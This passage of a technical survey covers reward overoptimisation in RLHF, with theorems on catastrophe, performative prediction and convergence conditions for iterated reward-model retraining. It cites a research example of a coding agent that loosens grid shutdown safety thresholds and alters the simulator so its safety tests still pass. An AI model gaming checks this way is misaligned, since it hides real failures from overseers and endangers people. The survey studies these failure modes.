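A school that knows the manipulation budget can allow for it by raising the cut-off, whereas a developer uses her limit to decide when to stop training. Even if she knows that her comparisons support 13.3 nats, she cannot correct for a policy that goes to 30, because the comparisons contain no further information for choosing between answers. She also has to estimate p, which she cannot observe directly. With 300,000 comparisons, lowering p from 1 to 0.001 moves the stopping point from 13.3 nats to 6.4.

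The first half of the proof also applies to losses, so in this model a policy within K nats of the base policy can lose at most σ√(2K) on average, which is two standard deviations at 2 nats. But this relies on the true reward being Gaussian, with no small group of disastrous answers. Another assumption is that an answer the designer knows nothing about is, on average, as good as one from the base policy. This is optimistic for an agent that can change the world in unfamiliar ways.

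### When unfamiliar outcomes are usually bad

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume instead that most outcomes an agent could bring about are much worse than the present. Their agent knows how its environment works and chooses whatever policy best achieves a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. They define catastrophe using two reference points:

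- **Contemporary value** is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over and does little harm.
- **Primordial value** is the best average true reward when a capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to people's preferences. A very capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

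Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, which must lie between these two values and at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not do this, because nobody would accept its code.

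Theorem 1 gives the least information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p_att) × D.

Here p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One comes up heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half a standard deviation.

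Suppose these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, a safe proxy needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons could not be enough. The requirement is so large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If she identifies only one safe outcome and the agent can't reach it, the agent moves on to the next item in its ranking. She needs about a million safe outcomes at the top of the list before she can expect one to be attainable.

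### How much depends on the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in Theorem 2 by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The result then depends on the attainability of a whole group. They argue that grouping may hardly help, because the outcomes in a group may be either all possible or all impossible.

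If attainability varies within groups, generalisation greatly reduces the information needed. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, so the information needed falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. If some group is almost always attainable, such as "the grid carries on as before", the bound falls to about 4 bits. The theorem then no longer shows that a safe proxy is hard to write, though this doesn't prove that writing one is easy.

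The same applies to a chatbot answering one known prompt. It can write any text, so every outcome has an attainability of 1. With many possible prompts, the problem becomes difficult again because the designer needs a safe answer for each one, unless what she learns from one prompt carries over to others. Aouad and colleagues' p represents the same kind of carry-over.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. These estimates depend on D being enormous. For D to reach a trillion bits with a threshold of 0.5, the primordial value plus half a standard deviation would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 2 trillion, which means almost every outcome would have to be extraordinarily close to worthless.

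The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes is unrelated to what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a November follow-up by the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives a reason to doubt this. People have spent a long time shaping the world to suit themselves, so its present state contains information about their preferences. An agent starts from that state, which makes it harder to treat the outcomes it can attain as unrelated to what people want.

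The follow-up replaces both reference points. The baseline is now the value if nobody deploys the agent. The lower point, called orthogonal value, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as filling a Minecraft world with random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls below the baseline by at least a fraction η of the difference between the two values. In a small grid world where the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

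In an early version of the March paper, Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now call that definition problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. Their new definition separates a broken vase from a ruined city more clearly. However, the follow-up does not extend the March theorems to the new definition, so it leaves open how much information a safe objective would then need.

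### Limiting capability by the right amount

The March paper also contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best policies that require no information and receives a KL penalty for moving away from them. The parameter λ, the inverse of the penalty coefficient β, measures the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and positive λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

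To prove it, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, where η is a small positive number. (This η is unrelated to the degree of catastrophe.) When λ is close to zero, the average true reward rises at a rate of

η × the average variance in true reward among the starting policies.

The rate is positive, so a little optimisation must help. Under strong optimisation, the choice can depend mostly on noise, because the true reward in this model never exceeds 1 while Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

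The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If η is 0.01 and the starting policies' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the initial rate of improvement is 0.0001 per unit of λ. The theorem does not give the best λ or the agent's gain at that point. It also assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality. If the worst policies tend to have the largest positive errors, the true reward can fall from the first step, as in Khalaf and colleagues' pattern of steady decline. It is then best not to optimise against the proxy at all.

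## Does retraining the reward model restore the guarantees?

In iterated RLHF, a developer whose policy has overoptimised the reward model collects new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, retrains the reward model on them, and optimises again. This addresses a main cause of overoptimisation, because strange outputs are no longer out-of-distribution once people have judged them. But each new reward model produces a new policy, whose outputs may expose other mistakes. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds of adversarial retraining, but that doesn't show that retraining converges in general.

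### Models that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of loop for any model whose use changes the data it is later applied to. For example, if a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Suppose 10% of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted default adds half a point to actual default. The bank predicts 10% and sees 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. The predictions approach 20%, where the bank sees what it predicted and has no reason to retrain. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning no other model would do better on the data this one causes. If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead, the predictions would go from 10% to 22% to 36.4% and would not converge.

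Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- **Smoothness:** the slope of the loss changes by at most s for each unit of change in the model's parameters or in the data.
- **Strong convexity:** the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction, so it has one clear minimum.
- **Low sensitivity:** changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε on average, where

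ε < m/s.

The paper writes β for s and γ for m, but here β is the KL coefficient. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εs/m. If the bank's loss is half the squared error, s and m are both 1, so the distance at least halves each round when ε is 0.5 and can grow when ε is 1.2.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. Without strong convexity, it can jump between two extreme models forever, however small ε is.

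Strategic classification is a special case in which the data change because applicants respond to the rule. Perdomo and colleagues simulated it with credit records from 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features. Changing these by a distance k cost k²/(2ε), so a larger ε meant a lower cost. An applicant's best response was to move each of the three features by ε times its weight in the rule. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A high manipulation cost therefore helps retraining converge and limits how far each applicant moves.

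Stability is a weaker goal than the strategic maximum. At 20%, the bank's prediction is right, but twice as many borrowers default as at the ordinary rate. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the best one when ε is small enough relative to m. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model.

### Iterated RLHF as strategic classification

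Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to iterated RLHF. The reward model takes the place of the bank's model, and the data are prompts with answers from a policy optimised for that reward model. A reward model is stable if retraining it on judgements of those answers leaves it unchanged. They infer that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised. This inference is too strong, because a small network might be unable to represent people's preferences accurately. It could be stable because it fits those judgements as well as any network of its size can, and still overrate some answers.

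They also argue that the sensitivity condition generally fails, because a slight change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. They don't prove this, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose the base policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often, and d is the first answer's score minus the second's. The optimal policy then gives the first answer with probability

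1 / (1 + exp(−d/β)).

The table shows what happens when retraining changes d from −0.0005 to +0.0005. The first three coefficients are the ones used by Wolf and colleagues, the Anthropic team, and Ouyang and colleagues.

| β | First answer's share before | First answer's share after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.02 | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| 0.1 | 49.9% | 50.1% |

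By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.0005 means people would prefer the first answer 50.0125% of the time. This preference would differ from chance by one standard error only after about 16 million comparisons. At β = 0.0001, the optimal policy therefore depends almost completely on a difference that no realistic set of human judgements could detect.

The share changes smoothly at every positive β, so some value of ε always applies in this example, but it can be far too large for convergence. Suppose outputs differ along a single scale, the base policy's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is a weight w times the position on the scale. Shifting the distribution by k gives a KL divergence of k²/2, so the optimal policy shifts it by w/β. An applicant in the credit simulation moves by εw, so ε in this case is 1/β. At β = 0.0001, ε is 10,000.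 Because m can never exceed s, convergence requires ε to be below 1, so β would have to be above 1.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more general results. Without a penalty, even the smallest change in the rewards can completely reverse the policy's choice between two tied answers. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, removes these jumps. When the base policy makes all outputs equally likely, this bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty. For a single choice, Xu shows that the total shift in the policy's probabilities is at most the largest change in any score divided by twice the bonus coefficient. In the last row of the table, if retraining moves the two scores by 0.0005 each in opposite directions, the bound is 0.25 percentage points, and the actual change is very slightly smaller.

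A strong penalty can therefore restore the sensitivity condition in an idealised case, but it also makes the policy respond less to real differences in quality. At β = 0.1, an answer that should score 0.1 higher than the other gets only 73% of the probability. Real retraining also probably changes scores by much more than 0.001. If it changed d from −0.5 to +0.5, the first answer's probability would rise from 0.7% to 99.3% even at β = 0.1.

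These calculations are for optimal policies. A training run stops after a limited number of small steps, so its policy may change less than an optimal one would.

### Neural networks and strong convexity

Even with a strong penalty, the reward model would still have to satisfy the condition on the loss. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) checked this for a small neural network used as a reward model by measuring the curvature of its loss at 81 points during training. At every point, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction, so it was not even convex.

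*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring strong convexity only in the network's predictions, which is easier to satisfy than strong convexity in its parameters. But it also requires that the data change little as measured by chi-squared divergence, which gives great weight to rare outputs that become common. When the first answer's share goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, the divergence is about 146.

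The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't quite meet the weaker requirement either. It depends only on differences between scores, so it stays flat when every score rises by the same amount. Its curvature also shrinks as the gap between two scores grows. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the preference, so it falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.01 when p is 99%. Limiting the range of the scores and fixing their average would help.

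Another approach is to choose at random among several models instead of looking for a single stable one. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. But a designer who switches at random between predicting 0.49 and 0.51 has an average squared error of 0.2601. On the same outcomes, the best fixed prediction, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25, so she could gain almost nothing by changing. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) builds on a result showing that such mixtures can be found without restricting how the data respond to the model. This avoids the sensitivity condition, but a stable mixture of reward models could still give high scores to bad answers.

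### Precise optimisers and noisy people

People who respond perfectly can also prevent retraining from settling. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational applicant either moves exactly to the cut-off or stays put. If the exam's applicants can add up to 2 points and the cut-off is 62, everyone with a true score between 60 and 62 moves to exactly 62, which leaves a gap just below it.

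Now suppose that one applicant in a hundred never manipulates. The only people with visible scores between 60 and 62 are honest applicants who deserve to pass, so a designer who retrains on these data lowers the cut-off to 60. Undeserving applicants with true scores from 58 to 60 then move to exactly 60. The designer raises the cut-off slightly to exclude them, and most of them follow. If all true scores are equally common, this repeats until the cut-off reaches about 61. About half the people exactly at the cut-off then deserve to pass, so raising it further no longer helps, and the designer lowers it back to 60. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this kind of cycle occurs whenever some people, but not all, never manipulate.

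Real populations rarely show such gaps. Many lenders used a cut-off of 620 for their best loans, but a 2003 dataset of credit scores shows no jump there. Scores on New York's high school exit exams jumped at the pass mark while teachers could adjust grades, but the jumps disappeared after reforms largely ended this practice. In the Kenyan experiment, participants' responses varied widely even when they could see the formula.

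Jagadeesan and colleagues' alternative model, in which people misjudge the rule, removes these gaps. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, changing the rule by a distance h shifts at most h/(2σ) of the probability in the distribution of people's features. For example, if σ is 1 point, moving the exam's cut-off by 0.1 points shifts at most 5% of the probability. In their simulation, these errors greatly reduced the swings between rounds.

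Human error therefore has much the same effect as a KL penalty, and Xu's bound has the same form, with the bonus coefficient in place of σ. People make these errors whether or not the designer wants them. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, argue that most people can't optimise against a complicated rule even if they can read it, so they pick the best of a few options. Reinforcement learning averages over thousands of scored outputs and can use differences that no person would notice. Applicants and policies therefore differ partly because people optimise less precisely, and a perfectly rational applicant would be as precise as the policy.

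However, the manipulation budget keeps ε low even though everyone responds perfectly, because nobody ever moves more than 2 points. When the exam's cut-off rises from 62 to 62.1, about 2% of applicants move up to 0.1 points further, and another 0.1% give up because they can no longer reach it. The average change is about 0.004 points for a 0.1-point rise, so ε is about 0.04. The cycle happens because the designer's loss is the number of wrong decisions, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex. A policy has no similar budget limiting how far its outputs move, because it can switch between two answers that have nothing in common.

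### Four rounds of retraining

Retraining may still work in practice without a guarantee. Wolf and colleagues tested it with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They compared several methods of carrying information from one round to the next, running four rounds with eight random seeds for nearly every method.

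| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, an equal sample from every round, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one, the average or lowest score of all of them, or one with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; ensembles gained most from larger ones |
| Starting policy | The base policy, the latest policy, or a blend | Restarting from the base policy was most reliable |

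Retraining helped. The first round's policy had a gold reward below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. Proxy and gold rewards also moved closer together with each round. But the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method. The distributions of proxy and gold rewards still moved apart at high divergence in every round.

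Pooling all the comparisons had its largest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Part of the reason is that the fourth reward model had four times as much data as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first model, so fresh comparisons must have helped too.

Pooling may also make the loop more stable. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data does not respond to the model, retraining converges as long as

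ε < m / ((1 − α) × s).

In the fourth round, three quarters of the pooled comparisons come from earlier policies and no longer change. If the formula applied directly, ε could be four times as large. This would help a system near the threshold but make little difference if ε were 10,000.

Overoptimised policies proved hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's outputs had become less varied, which left fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending the policy with its earlier version gave steady improvement on average but did not repair the most overoptimised runs.

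The theory gives another reason to restart from the base policy. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always causes the same data, no matter when it is used. Restarting makes this roughly true, apart from randomness in training. If training continues from the latest policy, the outputs also depend on all the earlier reward models. Divergence from the base policy also builds up, because the KL penalty in each round is measured from the policy that the previous round produced.

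These experiments do not show whether retraining would eventually reach a stable reward model. The gains faded after three rounds, which could mean that the loop was settling or that reward models with 70 to 160 million parameters had learned as much as they could. The experiments used a coefficient of 0.0001, where the sensitivity condition is least likely to hold, so retraining can evidently help even without the guarantee.

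### When retraining reinforces mistakes

Gauthier and colleagues describe a less favourable outcome, which they call alignment collapse. A policy trained to maximise only its current reward moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. New labels may correct those ratings, but by then the policy has moved to other answers that are rare in the reward model's training data. If the reward model cannot represent people's preferences well, or is retrained with little of its old data, correcting its ratings of some answers can cause errors in its ratings of others.

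They demonstrated this in a simulation in which the true reward was a single peak in ten dimensions. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent outputs. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. Training on the 500 most recent outputs did not reliably prevent the drift. The policy did approach the peak when the reward model was trained on all past outputs, or when it had 256 units per layer. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooled data work best.

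Gauthier and colleagues also changed the policy's objective to account for how its outputs will affect the next reward model. The simplest version uses the change in an answer's score from the latest retraining. If the score fell from 5 to 4, the reward model had probably been overrating that kind of answer, so the method subtracts a multiple of the drop. If the score rose, it adds a bonus.

They tested a related correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds of updates, using a second language model in place of human judges. When the correction used the second model's preferences directly, an AI judge preferred the resulting answers to those from standard iterated RLHF in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The version a developer could use in practice, which relies only on changes in the reward model's predictions, helped only a little. The judge preferred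 its answers in 55% of the comparisons that were not ties, and 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties.

### Updating the reward model during training

Other researchers update the reward model during training instead of waiting for a full round to finish. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between training the reward model and training the policy, using simulated human choices. The paper reports that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then got much worse. Its method avoids this decline by adding an "affirmative nudge" to the policy update, and it did better than the tested methods that had no reward model.

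Smaller steps do not remove the need for low sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues also analysed a designer who adjusts her model slightly after each new batch of data. For very small steps, their proof of convergence requires

ε < m/(m + s),

which is stricter than the condition for full retraining. If m is 1 and s is 2, ε has to be below 1/3 instead of 1/2. They leave open whether small steps really need the stricter condition or whether a better proof could relax it.

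New human judgements are expensive, so some methods update the reward model without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the original comparisons to match what the policy now writes. For example, if the policy has become ten times as likely to write a certain pair of answers, that pair counts ten times as much. Policies trained this way reached a higher final reward than policies trained with standard RLHF, which stopped improving early. But reweighting can't add information about answers missing from the original comparisons, and if a few pairs receive most of the weight, the reward model learns from very little data.

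*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity so it can adapt as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores at every step to sort the policy's answers into a better and a worse group, leaving out ambiguous cases, and then trains the reward model to separate the groups more clearly. This may sharpen judgements that are already mostly right, but if the reward model confidently overrates gibberish, the gibberish goes into the better group and the update strengthens the mistake.
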